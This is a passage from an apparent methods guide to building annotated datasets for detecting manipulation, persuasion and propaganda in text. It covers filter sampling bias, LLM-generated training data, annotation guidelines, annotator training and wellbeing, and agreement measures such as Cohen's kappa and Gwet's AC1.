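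### Estimating what the filter missed

A filter causes selection bias because annotators never see the manipulation it misses, so tests on the filtered dataset can't count those misses. GPT-4 Turbo, with no extra training, missed 127 of 399 manipulative dialogues in one MentalManip test set, even though GPT-4 had helped select the data. GPT-4 presumably also missed many manipulative dialogues when filtering the film collection, and nobody labelled those.

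Teams can fix this by also labelling a random sample of the text their filter did not flag. In the invented example below, a team has 100,000 comments. It labels half of the comments its filter flagged and one in a hundred of the rest, then tests a detector on both labelled groups.

| | Flagged by the filter | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 3,000 | 97,000 |
| Comments labelled | 1,500 | 970 |
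| Manipulative comments found | 500 | 10 |
| Estimated total of manipulative comments | 1,000 (500 × 2) | 1,000 (10 × 100) |
| Manipulative comments the detector caught | 450 | 2 |
| Estimated total it would catch | 900 (450 × 2) | 200 (2 × 100) |

The detector's recall is 0.90 on the flagged comments but only 0.55 (1,100 of 2,000) across all comments. The team found 510 manipulative comments by labelling 2,470, whereas a random sample of that size would have contained about 50. The estimate of manipulative comments outside the filter is based on only the ten comments in the last column, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 1,800.

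*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more refined version that Pinterest runs every day. Items with higher risk scores from a model are more likely to be selected, but every item has some chance, and the researchers weight each result by the inverse of the item's chance of selection.

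Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, which is risky when the target is rare. If the labeller has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless items, and the true share of violations is *θ*, then

measured share = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

With a recall *r* of 0.9, a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.05 and a true share of 0.02, the measured share is 0.067, more than three times the true share. People should therefore label the random sample, or at least enough of it to estimate *r* and *f* and correct the measured share.

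A team can also add a random check after finishing the main dataset. For *ABCD-LINK* (2025), a dataset of links between related documents, annotators first judged only links that a model suggested. The researchers then labelled every link in about 10% of two collections to estimate how many links the model had missed.

The effect on test scores can be large. In Tonneau and colleagues' Nigerian study, detectors reached an average precision of 83% to 90% on the usual kind of selected data but 34% on the random sample. Average precision summarises a detector's precision across all levels of recall. Part of the drop occurs because false alarms easily outnumber correct flags when only one tweet in 600 is hateful. The rest may come from forms of hate speech missing from the training data, but average precision alone can't separate these two causes.

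Gao, Li and colleagues partly followed this advice in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025). For their dataset ReaMent, they took 102,000 random dialogues from transcripts of web videos and filtered them with Llama 3 and key phrases from MentalManip. They then added a random sample of unflagged dialogues, for a total of 9,401 candidates, and kept 5,000 after annotation. But they don't report how many of the unflagged dialogues turned out to be manipulative, so readers can't estimate how much manipulation the filter missed.

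### When the prompt supplies the label

Generating text avoids the problem of rarity, because a team can prompt a model for 1,000 appeals to guilt. People still labelled the generated scenes in IMPACTeen and the generated conversations in ChatbotManip. A team can skip human labelling by using the label it requested in the prompt, as Gao and colleagues did when they expanded the training data from MentalManip and two other datasets.

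Their method gives Llama 3 two "parent" dialogues with the same label. The model picks lines that serve different purposes, such as accusing or reassuring, and combines them into a new dialogue, changing the tone, roles and themes and making the result flow naturally. It then explains why the parents are or aren't manipulative, and revises the new dialogue so that their label still fits. For MentalManip, the researchers generated 1,700 manipulative dialogues this way and a proportionate number of harmless ones.

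Gao and colleagues had 12 annotators for ReaMent, each of whom had matched at least 85% of the labels on 100 MentalManip dialogues. Three of the 12 also checked 200 generated dialogues. At least two of the three agreed with the intended label on 95 of 98 manipulative dialogues and 91 of 102 harmless ones. The check was lenient because they saw the parent dialogues each new one was generated from and knew the parents' label. Someone who read only the new dialogue might have disagreed more often.

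To isolate the benefit of the generated dialogues, the researchers trained the same model on four versions of the data, three of them the same size.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original dialogues | 0.591 | 0.581 |
| Plus copies of the originals | 0.635 | 0.621 |
| Plus dialogues from a simpler prompt | 0.643 | 0.632 |
| Plus dialogues from the full method | 0.668 | 0.659 |

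More than half of the gain in accuracy came from repeating the originals. The scores in the first row are identical to those for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on a set of courtroom dialogues, so the test probably didn't use MentalManip. On the 208 courtroom dialogues in the test set, the full method got about seven more right than repeating the originals did.

On MentalManip, Gao and colleagues report only the combined effect of the generated dialogues and a new training procedure. Together, these raised the accuracy of three small models by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points over the best alternative for each, which is 8 to 11 more correct answers out of 583. Macro F1 rose by 4 to 9 points.

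In one of the printed examples of generated text, a character who is trying to stop someone leaving is told "You're trying to guilt trip me into staying" and answers "Maybe a little." Real manipulators seldom admit it so readily. A model asked to produce manipulation tends to make it obvious, so generated text can lack the borderline cases on which annotators would disagree.

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) measured how much the generation prompt affects detection. They had four language models paraphrase persuasive texts, rewrite them more subtly or more intensely, or write new ones from a one-sentence summary. The same four models then tried to detect the persuasion. F1 was 9.75% higher on the texts written from summaries than on the human-written originals, and 20.42% lower on the subtle rewrites. A team that used only texts written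 from summaries would overestimate how well its detector works.

Two annotators checked 400 of the English texts and agreed that 88.2% were persuasive and faithful to both the source and the instructions. The other texts mostly had small factual errors, so the models usually did what the prompt asked. The study covered persuasion in general, and an instruction to write persuasive text is much easier to follow than an instruction to write manipulative text.

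Generated text is also repetitive. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) calls this a core limitation. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) recommends adding generated text to a small real dataset rather than replacing a large one with it. Keeping generated text out of the test sets is a more important precaution, which Gao and colleagues took with their generated dialogues.

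### Hard negatives and topic balance

A detector also needs hard negatives, which are harmless texts that are easy to mistake for manipulation. The most useful are forceful but fair arguments:

"The school's water has six times the legal limit of lead. Children drink it every day you wait. The lab report is on the council's website. Read it, and sign before Friday's vote."

If the facts are right, this is rational persuasion, although it is urgent and frightening. A detector trained with only small talk as harmless examples will probably flag it. Quotations are also hard negatives, since someone may repeat a manipulative message to complain about it. In Tonneau and colleagues' one-day Twitter sample, detectors gave high scores to neutral tweets that mentioned other people's hate speech. About a third of the 50 top-scoring tweets in each language or country were offensive but not hateful.

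A filter's false alarms provide hard negatives with little extra work. Debating forums are another source, and Kong and colleagues took both their rational and their manipulative comments from the same forum. But a test set needs easy negatives too. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 35% of MentalManip's harmless dialogues, which probably overstates its false-alarm rate on everyday conversation, since many of those dialogues were included only because GPT-4 had already flagged them.

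Each label needs a similar mix of topics and authors. If most of the manipulative comments are about water and most of the fair ones are about parking, a detector can score well by looking for the word "water". It can likewise learn an author's style if one person wrote most of the texts with a given label. Rahman and colleagues point to an older hate speech dataset in which one user had written 96% of the racist tweets. A team can limit the number of texts per author and thread, count the labels within each topic and reserve one whole topic for testing.

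### Context, privacy and licences

Annotators often need the earlier messages, as SafePersuasion's missing threads showed. It's best to save these and the thread title during collection, because users may delete them later. Transcripts also need checking against the recording. One ReaMent dialogue contains the phrase "mommy's little hell", which looks like an automatic transcription error.

Real conversations raise privacy problems that film scripts don't. Calling an identifiable person manipulative can harm them, and someone might identify a speaker by searching online for a distinctive sentence. Gao and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, replaced speakers' names with "Person1" and "Person2" and removed other identifying details. These steps reduce the risk, but the people in the videos didn't agree to have their conversations labelled.

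A team that is allowed to read a text isn't always allowed to republish it. Gao and colleagues followed the source platforms' terms and released ReaMent for research only, so a company might not be able to use it to train a commercial detector. If the terms forbid republishing, a team can release its labels with links to the original texts, but the dataset then loses the text of any post that is deleted.

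## Writing the guidelines and training the annotators

Before annotators start, the team has to decide how much text each label covers. In articles and posts, a label can cover a document, a sentence or a span. In conversations, it can cover a single turn or the whole dialogue.

| Unit | What the annotator does | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Reads to the end and answers once | Which passage uses the technique |
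| Sentence | Answers for every sentence | Which words matter, and any technique that needs two sentences |
| Span | Finds the words and marks where they start and end | Little, but annotators often disagree about the boundaries |
| Turn | Answers for every message | Pressure that builds up over several messages |
| Dialogue | Reads the exchange and answers once | Who used the technique, and when |

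Published figures for annotation effort are hard to compare because the tasks differ. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), annotators took 152 seconds on average to label a whole tweet, and many tweets had several parts that called for different labels. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators took about 6.6 minutes per IMPACTeen scene, but they answered up to ten questions about each one. The European Commission's annotation guidelines, *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023), describe a much larger effort, in which more than 35 people worked over eight months and marked about 40,000 spans in roughly 1,000 documents, including spans for a second task.

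Labelling whole documents takes little effort, but the labels are not very informative when the text is full of persuasion. In the Slavic-language corpus introduced in the first section, the average Polish document contains nearly 60 marked spans, so "contains persuasion" would be true of almost every document. Sentence labels are more informative, because only 46% of the Polish sentences contain a technique. Piskorski and colleagues converted their spans into sentence labels with no extra annotation, but sentence labels can't be converted back into spans.

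For conversations, a good compromise is to show annotators the whole dialogue, have them mark the turn where each technique appears, and ask for one safety label at the end. In the scene about Kuba's ripped jeans, this would have shown at once that the two annotators were thinking of different speakers.

### Where a span starts and ends

Annotators can agree that a sentence is slanted and still mark different words. For *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), three researchers experienced in such work marked biased words in news statements. In a sentence about the anti-abortion movement, only one of them marked "on abortion rights". After a discussion, they agreed on "greatest legal triumph" and "curdling".

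The general rule in the Commission guidelines is to mark the smallest amount of text that lets a reader spot the technique. Each technique also has its own rule. The sentences below are invented.

| Technique | What to mark | Sentence | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | The label, with any quotation marks | The mayor, "Poison Pam", refused to comment. | "Poison Pam" |
| Loaded language | Only the emotional words | They are pumping filth into our homes. | filth |
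| Appeal to fear | The feared event | Sign now, or your children will be drinking poison by summer. | your children will be drinking poison by summer |
| Appeal to popularity | The appeal and the conclusion it supports | Every other street has signed, so it must be right. | The whole sentence |
| Repetition | Every occurrence, including the first | Clean water for our children. Clean water for our parents. | Clean water (twice) |

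An annotator would also mark "poison" in the third sentence as loaded language.

Within the "justification" family of techniques, annotators include the conclusion in the span for appeals to popularity, authority and values, but mark only the threat for appeals to fear. A detector trained on these spans has to learn the difference. A team writing its own guidelines could avoid this by using one rule for the whole family.

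Annotators can still disagree about how to apply some rules. When marking loaded language, they should include an extra word only if it adds emotion. In "Russian invasion of Ukraine", Piskorski and colleagues mark "Russian invasion" because they judge that "Russian" adds emotion and "of Ukraine" doesn't. An annotator could reasonably argue that "Russian" just identifies the army.

### What a guideline entry needs

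Each entry in the Commission guidelines has a definition, examples in several languages and an instruction on what to mark. Some also have a note on a similar technique. The entry for whataboutism has a note distinguishing it from an appeal to hypocrisy, but doesn't distinguish it from a red herring. The entry defines whataboutism as a charge of hypocrisy, but the note loosens this definition by allowing other irrelevant attacks, such as the claim that an unelected president can't handle a crisis. An annotator who followed the note could use the label for almost any accusation that changes the subject.

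A fuller entry could look like this:

| Part | Entry for whataboutism |
|---|---|
| Definition | The writer answers a criticism by accusing the critic of something else. |
| Example | "You ask about lead? What about the money your association lost?" |
| What to mark | Only the sentence, or part of a sentence, that makes the accusation |
| Easily confused with | Red herring; appeal to hypocrisy |
| How to choose | If there is no accusation, choose red herring. If the accusation is about the same topic as the criticism, choose appeal to hypocrisy. If it is about a different topic, choose whataboutism. |

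Suppose a residents' association has asked the new water supplier about lead, and the supplier posts this reply:

"You ask about the lead in the school's pipes. Last month we planted 400 trees around the reservoir. And where was your association when the old supplier let sewage into the river?"

The first sentence only repeats the question. The second changes the subject without accusing anyone, so it is a red herring. In the third, the supplier accuses the association of ignoring a different problem, so it is whataboutism. If the supplier had instead written that the association's own hall still has lead pipes, the label would be appeal to hypocrisy.

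The difficult part is deciding how broad a topic is. An annotator who thinks the topic is "safe water" will treat lead and sewage as the same topic and choose the label "appeal to hypocrisy". The entry therefore needs one more sentence, such as "Take the topic from the words of the criticism." Under that rule, the topic here is "lead in the school's pipes", and sewage in a river is clearly a different topic.

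Guidelines also need rules that apply to every technique. Those of Piskorski and colleagues include the following:

- If you doubt that a technique is there, mark nothing.
- If you're sure there is a technique but not which one, choose the family label, such as "distraction".
- Don't check facts. A true statement can still use a technique.
- Don't use outside knowledge or your own opinion of the topic.
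- Separate using a technique from reporting it. "The supplier is frightening people into signing" describes an appeal to fear but doesn't make one.

The first rule prevents false labels but leads annotators to miss more techniques. Annotators can't always follow the rule on outside knowledge. For example, to recognise causal oversimplification, they have to know that the problem has other causes.

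The names of techniques matter because annotators tend to work from the name and forget the definition. In the Commission project, annotators overused the "simplification" labels, which cover specific patterns of faulty reasoning, by applying them to texts that merely left something out. The team had more success with descriptive names that kept the older term in brackets, as in "Appeal to Popularity (Bandwagon)".

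### Choosing annotators

Crowd workers are easy to recruit in large numbers. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) describes a media-bias dataset with 784 of them. But a team can't spend weeks teaching 784 people two dozen persuasion techniques, so crowd workers are better suited to simple questions about how an ordinary reader reacts to a text.

Students are cheaper than professionals and easier to train than a crowd. For *ARGUS* (2026), seven undergraduates with a background in language processing decided whether online comments told a story. After a short training session, they reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.40. They fell into two groups whose members tended to agree with each other, which the researchers take as evidence of two stable views of what a story is. Longer training might have made the two groups agree, but only by making one of them give up its view.

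Trained linguists and professional annotators are used to following long guidelines and marking exact boundaries, but they aren't necessarily experts in argument, as the meme project described below shows.

Domain experts seem to label more consistently than other annotators. When Markiewicz and colleagues had annotators label the techniques in IMPACTeen, the psychologists and communication experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 in the first round and 0.41 when they relabelled the same texts a few weeks later. The teachers, parents and teenagers stayed at 0.29. The experts also repeated their own earlier answers more often (0.51 against 0.39). There were only ten experts, so these differences could partly reflect the individuals.

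The wrong expertise can hinder annotators. In the Commission project, people who had worked in journalism or fact-checking kept checking whether claims were true. Motivation also mattered, and Piskorski and colleagues advise against relying on volunteers who annotate as a side project, because the team spent much time training people who later delivered poor work or none.

### From training to the main round

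1. Training. An experienced annotator goes through the guidelines with the group. The Commission's annotators then labelled a practice article containing exactly three examples of each technique. The team later added online flashcards, each showing a marked passage with 50 characters of context on either side. Annotators named the technique, compared their answer with the correct one and rated how close they had been, and the cards they found hard came up more often.

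2. Qualification test. Candidates label texts for which the team already has answers, and only those who do well enough continue. Gao and colleagues' threshold of 85% is an example. The Commission team regretted not testing people earlier, since it discovered some of the poor work only when curators came to merge the labels. For the safety label, the test should contain only clear cases. Otherwise it will select people who share the team's opinions on borderline ones.

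3. Pilot round. Annotators independently label a small batch of real texts. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a dataset of arguments with unstated parts, an expert then reviewed each person's batch for systematic errors. Someone who misreads one definition will make the same mistake hundreds of times in the main round.

4. Discussion. The group talks through its disagreements, and the team rewrites any unclear entries. In *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025), nine annotators and two moderators repeated the pilot and discussion until the labelling was stable.

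5. Main round. Annotators work independently, with regular checks. The Commission team sent out weekly reports comparing each annotator's labels with those of others who had read the same documents. It also rotated the pairs where it had enough people, so that no two annotators could develop private habits together.

Having annotators relabel the same articles after a discussion can overstate how much the discussion helped. For *When Agents Persuade* (2026), three people sorted 500 news articles into propaganda and non-propaganda. One of them read all 500 and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 and 0.60 with the other two. After a discussion, they labelled the articles again and reached 0.87 and 0.84. They had just discussed these articles, so the team would have needed new ones to find out whether the three now understood the task in the same way.

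Researchers who want to compare different groups' opinions should be careful with discussion. After the first round, Markiewicz and colleagues held a question-and-answer session but used none of the texts as examples, to avoid influencing anyone's judgement.

### The Slavic corpus and its hardest techniques

Piskorski and colleagues set up a team for each language in their corpus, with at least two annotators, a curator and a coordinator. All were native speakers with experience of linguistic annotation. They used the Commission guidelines and attended live training. Two annotators labelled each document, and the curator checked the labels against the guidelines and corrected them. The teams met regularly, which kept the labels consistent across the three languages.

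| | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Parliamentary debates | Parliamentary debates | Telegram posts |
| Documents | 79 | 53 | 90 |
| Average words per document | 1,146 | 1,215 | 359 |
| Marked spans | 3,275 | 3,048 | 1,089 |

The 222 documents contain 7,412 spans in all. The researchers name the techniques that annotators found hardest to detect and explain why:

- Whataboutism and red herring: in a complicated debate, a change of topic can seem relevant.
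- Straw man: even an annotator who remembers the original argument may miss a slight distortion of it.
- False equivalence: the comparison looks balanced, and only someone who knows the subject can see what is wrong with it.
- Causal and consequential oversimplification: people like simple explanations, and the annotator has to think of the causes or outcomes that the speaker left out.
- Obfuscation: the annotator has to notice that an impressive sentence has no clear meaning.

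Most of these techniques depend on something outside the marked words, either earlier parts of the debate or facts about the world. The rule against outside knowledge makes false equivalence even harder to label, so a team that wants this label should probably give annotators a short factual briefing on each topic.

### Annotating under an expert's eye

Two annotators who misunderstand a definition in the same way will agree with each other and both be wrong. To measure this kind of error, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) had an expert in argumentation check an annotation project while it was running (*Annotating the Annotators*).

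Two companies labelled 10,000 memes for 22 persuasion techniques. According to the data page, *Annotation of Persuasion Techniques on Memes*, the memes come from a 2024 SemEval competition. The annotators studied the guidelines, watched a video tutorial and practised on a sample that covered every technique. Two people then labelled each meme, first from the words alone and then with the picture. They met a consolidator, who helped them agree on one set of labels. The whole process cost an average of $2.06 per meme.

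Each week, the expert relabelled about 100 of the finished memes and discussed the errors with the team. The expert checked 1,661 memes in total and found three types of error.

| Error | Meaning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | The expert found a technique that the team had not labelled | 1,102 | 55% |
| Incorrect | The team labelled a technique that the expert thought was absent | 706 | 35% |
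| Substituted | Both marked nearly the same words but chose different techniques | 193 | 10% |

The number of substitutions understates how often annotators confused two techniques, because Bassi and colleagues counted substitutions only in the text step, where they could compare spans. If the team labelled a picture a smear and the expert labelled it name-calling, that one mistake counted as both an incorrect label and a missed one.

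#### Agreement and correctness

The consolidation meetings brought the labels much closer to the expert's. Before the meetings, the annotators' average agreement with the expert was poor, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.13 and 0.38 depending on the week. The consolidated labels scored between 0.46 and 0.61.

The researchers then tested whether labels were more often correct in weeks when annotators agreed more. The correlations were low and not significant. A moderate link could still exist, because the analysis covered only about 13 weeks, and with so few data points a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The agreement figures also varied within a fairly narrow range, which makes a link harder to detect. Even so, a team that knows only how well its annotators agree can't tell how many labels are wrong.

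#### Which errors feedback reduced

The larger company's annotators had no feedback before the first week. Compared with that week, they made significantly fewer errors in weeks 3 and 4, and over the rest of the project as a whole, but not in week 2. Incorrect labels came in bursts. In weeks 3 and 7, for instance, annotators overused thought-terminating cliché (called "conversation killer" in the Commission list), loaded language and repetition, but these errors dropped quickly after the expert pointed them out. Missed labels were more persistent, with annotators overlooking loaded language, name-calling and smears throughout the project.

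Bassi and colleagues suggest that annotators choose incorrect labels because they misunderstand definitions, which an expert can explain, and miss labels partly because they are overloaded or their attention lapses. That is plausible, since someone keeping 22 techniques in mind will overlook some. But the project had no comparison group without feedback, so annotators may have improved through practice, and an unusually bad week tends to be followed by a better one anyway. The "correct" answers also came from a single expert, whose work the researchers checked only informally, so other experts might have missed some of the same labels.

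If annotators miss techniques because they are overloaded, more explanation won't help much. A team could instead ask them to reread each text with a short list of the techniques they miss most.

#### When to schedule the next check

Expert time is expensive, so Bassi and colleagues built a model to decide when to use it. Annotators make *N* decisions on their own, each with a probability *p* of being wrong, and every undetected error costs *c*. The expert then checks the next *M* decisions for a fee *d* and finds *Z* errors. After the feedback, the annotators' error rate falls to

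*p*′ = *p* / (1 + *bZ*),

where *b* measures how much they learn from each error. The expected total cost is

*T*(*p*) = *cNp* + *a*ᴺ(*d* + *a* × the expected value of *T*(*p*′)).

The first term is the cost of errors before the check. The second is the expert's fee plus the cost of the rest of the project. The factor *a*, just below 1, makes later costs count slightly less, which keeps the total finite. The best schedule uses the *N* that makes *T* smallest.

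In the researchers' example, *a* is 0.999, *b* is 0.00046, *c* is 5, *d* is 150 and *M* is 362 decisions, or about 100 memes. If annotators are wrong 80% of the time, the expert should step in after 294 decisions, or about 80 memes. The expert would then find around 290 errors, and the error rate would fall from 80% to 71%. Better annotators gain less from a check. If they started with an error rate of 20%, the same check would find about 72 errors and lower the rate only to 19%.

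The estimated cost of the model's schedule is 4,716, against 5,469 for fixed weekly checks, a saving of 14%. The researchers warn against taking this comparison literally, because they didn't run the project both ways. The model also assumes that the error rate only ever falls, whereas the actual rate jumped at the seventh and eleventh checks, and it treats all errors alike, although feedback did little to reduce missed labels. A team could still check often at the start, then less often, and return to frequent checks if errors rise.

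### Political leanings

Much of the text in these datasets is political, and annotators' own political views can affect how they label it. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) summarises studies in which people's views of political parties influenced how they labelled political texts, possibly without their noticing. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of misogynistic hate speech, the political leanings and sexist attitudes of 109 crowd workers affected how often their labels matched those of experts.

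"Propaganda" seems especially prone to this. In *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024), many teams labelled the same 1,800 texts for both bias and propaganda. The more teams called a text biased against Palestine, the more called it propaganda (a correlation of 0.74). For texts biased against Israel, the correlation was much weaker and negative. The correlations alone can't show whether the collection contained more propaganda against one side or the teams used the word more readily for one kind of bias.

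*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) argues that annotators should label techniques instead of political positions, so that their own views have less influence. This should help, but two annotators can still disagree about whether "invasion" is loaded. Recruiting annotators with different ideological stances, as the researchers did for *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), is a further safeguard. By contrast, 44% of the 784 crowd workers in the media-bias dataset leaned left and 27% leaned right, so a majority vote would tend to favour the left's view of what counts as bias.

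A team can test annotators for political bias with pairs of comments that differ only in their target, mixed in with the rest of their work. An annotator might see "The council is selling our children's health" and, weeks later, "The protesters are selling our children's health". An annotator who marks only one as loaded language is probably reacting to the target.

### Fatigue

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Over seven batches of 500 tweets, their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60. Two of the three also began giving the same label many times in a row, a sign that they were labelling without paying close attention. Speed was a poor warning sign because the students got faster early on,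 while agreement was still high, and agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had levelled off.

Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend a short time window for each batch. However, students who label the same tweet in the same minute may well be sitting together, and although the software hid their answers, they could still talk. A short window might then raise agreement without improving the labels. It's safer to repeat some early texts in later batches and check whether annotators still give their original answers.

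Labelling sessions should also be short. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), people labelling conversations showed signs of fatigue after an hour. MentalManip's annotators began to see manipulation everywhere after long sessions, which shows that tiredness can distort safety labels.

### Distressing text

Annotators of harmful persuasion may read threats, hatred and encouragement to self-harm for weeks. *Locating Risk* (2025) lists effects that studies have found in people who work with harmful content, including burnout, secondary trauma (distress from other people's suffering), post-traumatic stress disorder and changes in belief. Changes in belief deserve particular attention here because the texts are written to persuade.

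To protect annotators' wellbeing, *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends at most three hours of annotation a day, with breaks and regular meetings where people can raise problems. In *STEMTOX* (2025), a project on toxic memes, annotators received only 50 items a day and had a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) adds a clear way to opt out and advises dividing the worst texts among the team.

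There is little evidence on which precautions protect annotators from distress. *Content moderator coping strategies*, a survey of content moderators, found that those who sought support from colleagues reported less distress, but that using wellbeing services was not linked to lower distress. The services may still help, since people who are already distressed are more likely to use them. At the least, annotators who work alone at home should have regular contact with each other.

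It's better to warn annotators what a batch contains and let them skip it without losing pay than to hide the worst words. *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) tested a system that concealed the targets of hateful comments from moderators, but an annotator who is labelling name-calling or othering needs to see those words.

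## Measuring agreement between annotators

The simplest measure of agreement between annotators is raw agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators gave the same label. It's easy to understand but misleading when one label is very common, because the annotators will then often match by chance.

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 correct for chance with the same formula,

score = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*),

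where *A* is raw agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. The measures differ in how they calculate *E*. In the table, *p* is the share of "yes" among all answers, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares for each of two annotators.

| Measure | *E* for a yes-or-no label | Case it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) | Two people who labelled all the same texts |
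| Fleiss' kappa | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | Several people, with the same number of answers for every text |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | Two or more people, when one answer is very common (a disputed use) |

With more than two annotators, *A* is the share of pairs that agree, averaged over the texts. If *a* people answer "yes" and *b* answer "no", the share for that text is

[*a*(*a* − 1) + *b*(*b* − 1)] / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* − 1)].

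Two annotators labelled the water comment in the first section "manipulation" and one labelled it "rational persuasion", so their agreement on it is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2), or one third.

With more than two labels, the agreement expected by chance (*E*) for Fleiss' kappa is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. For AC1, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives *E* as the sum of share × (1 − share) over all labels, divided by the number of labels minus one.

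Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha suits projects in which some annotators skipped some texts, because it can handle missing answers. It is closer to Fleiss' kappa than to Cohen's kappa, because it pools everyone's answers. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels it differs from a Fleiss-type score only by a small correction for sample size. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing a measure, therefore misses this difference from Cohen's kappa when it calls the two equivalent for two annotators with no missing answers.

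Alpha also lets the team decide how serious each disagreement is. On a seven-point scale, ratings of 6 and 7 can count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 7. Weighted kappa does the same for two annotators. Correlation is a poor substitute because if one annotator always rates three points higher than another, their ratings correlate perfectly even though they never agree.

*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative chatbot behaviour, compares scores from people and an AI judge for 1,680 dialogues. The judge's scores were mostly between 20 and 40, while some people's scores ranged from 0 to 120. The researchers rescaled each person's scores to the same average and spread, then found a correlation of 0.459 with the judge, which they call strong evidence for consistency. But the rescaling removed any disagreement about how manipulative the dialogues were overall, and the correlation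 means the two sets of scores share only about 21% of their variation.

### How imbalance changes the score

Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 texts as manipulative or not manipulative. They disagree on ten texts: only the first annotator labels five of them manipulative, and only the second labels the other five manipulative. Their raw agreement is therefore 90%.

| | Balanced | Lopsided | No joint "no" |
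|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Both say no | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

In the lopsided case, each annotator says "yes" to 90 texts. Chance agreement for kappa is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Chance agreement for AC1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. Both scores would be the same if the annotators agreed on "no" for 85 texts and "yes" for five, which is closer to what a team gets for a rare technique.

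Raw agreement estimates how often a second annotator would repeat the first one's answer. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If two people each said "yes" to 90 of 100 texts picked at random, they would agree on about 82. The real annotators agreed on 90, which is eight of the 18 additional agreements possible, so kappa is about 0.44. AC1 uses a much lower baseline because Gwet assumes that annotators guess only on texts they find hard. It therefore stays close to raw agreement when one answer dominates.

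AC1 can be high even when annotators never agree on the rarer answer. In the last column, no text gets a "no" from both annotators, yet AC1 is slightly higher than before. Random answers can also produce a respectable AC1. The two annotators in the first section who each call 80% of texts manipulative at random would have a kappa of about 0 but an AC1 of 0.53. AC1 also depends on the number of labels, so adding a third label that nobody uses would raise it from 0.80 to 0.87 in the balanced case.

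Menzner and Leidner cite Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair the original estimate. They recommend choosing the main measure in advance and reporting at least one other, so that nobody can pick the most flattering score afterwards.

The case for AC1 is that a few rare answers can have a large effect on kappa. With 100 texts, the 95% margin of error for kappa is about ±0.12 in the balanced case and ±0.29 in the lopsided one. Kappa also becomes uninformative when one annotator always gives the same answer. This happened in some samples from *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that used language models to find AI harms in social media comments and had two annotators check the output. Kappa was 0.000 in those samples because someone who always says "yes" agrees with a colleague exactly as often as the colleague says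 "yes", which is also the agreement expected by chance. The researchers took the high AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability, but such samples can't show whether the two annotators would recognise the same wrong outputs.

Safety labels are often lopsided, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa. Publishing the counts is better still. In the lopsided example, at least one annotator said "no" to 15 texts, but both said "no" to only five.

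Many papers describe their scores using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the scale doesn't suit AC1. Someone who applied it to AC1 anyway could describe agreement in the lopsided example as "almost perfect" instead of "moderate", even though the labels are the same.

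### ChatbotManip

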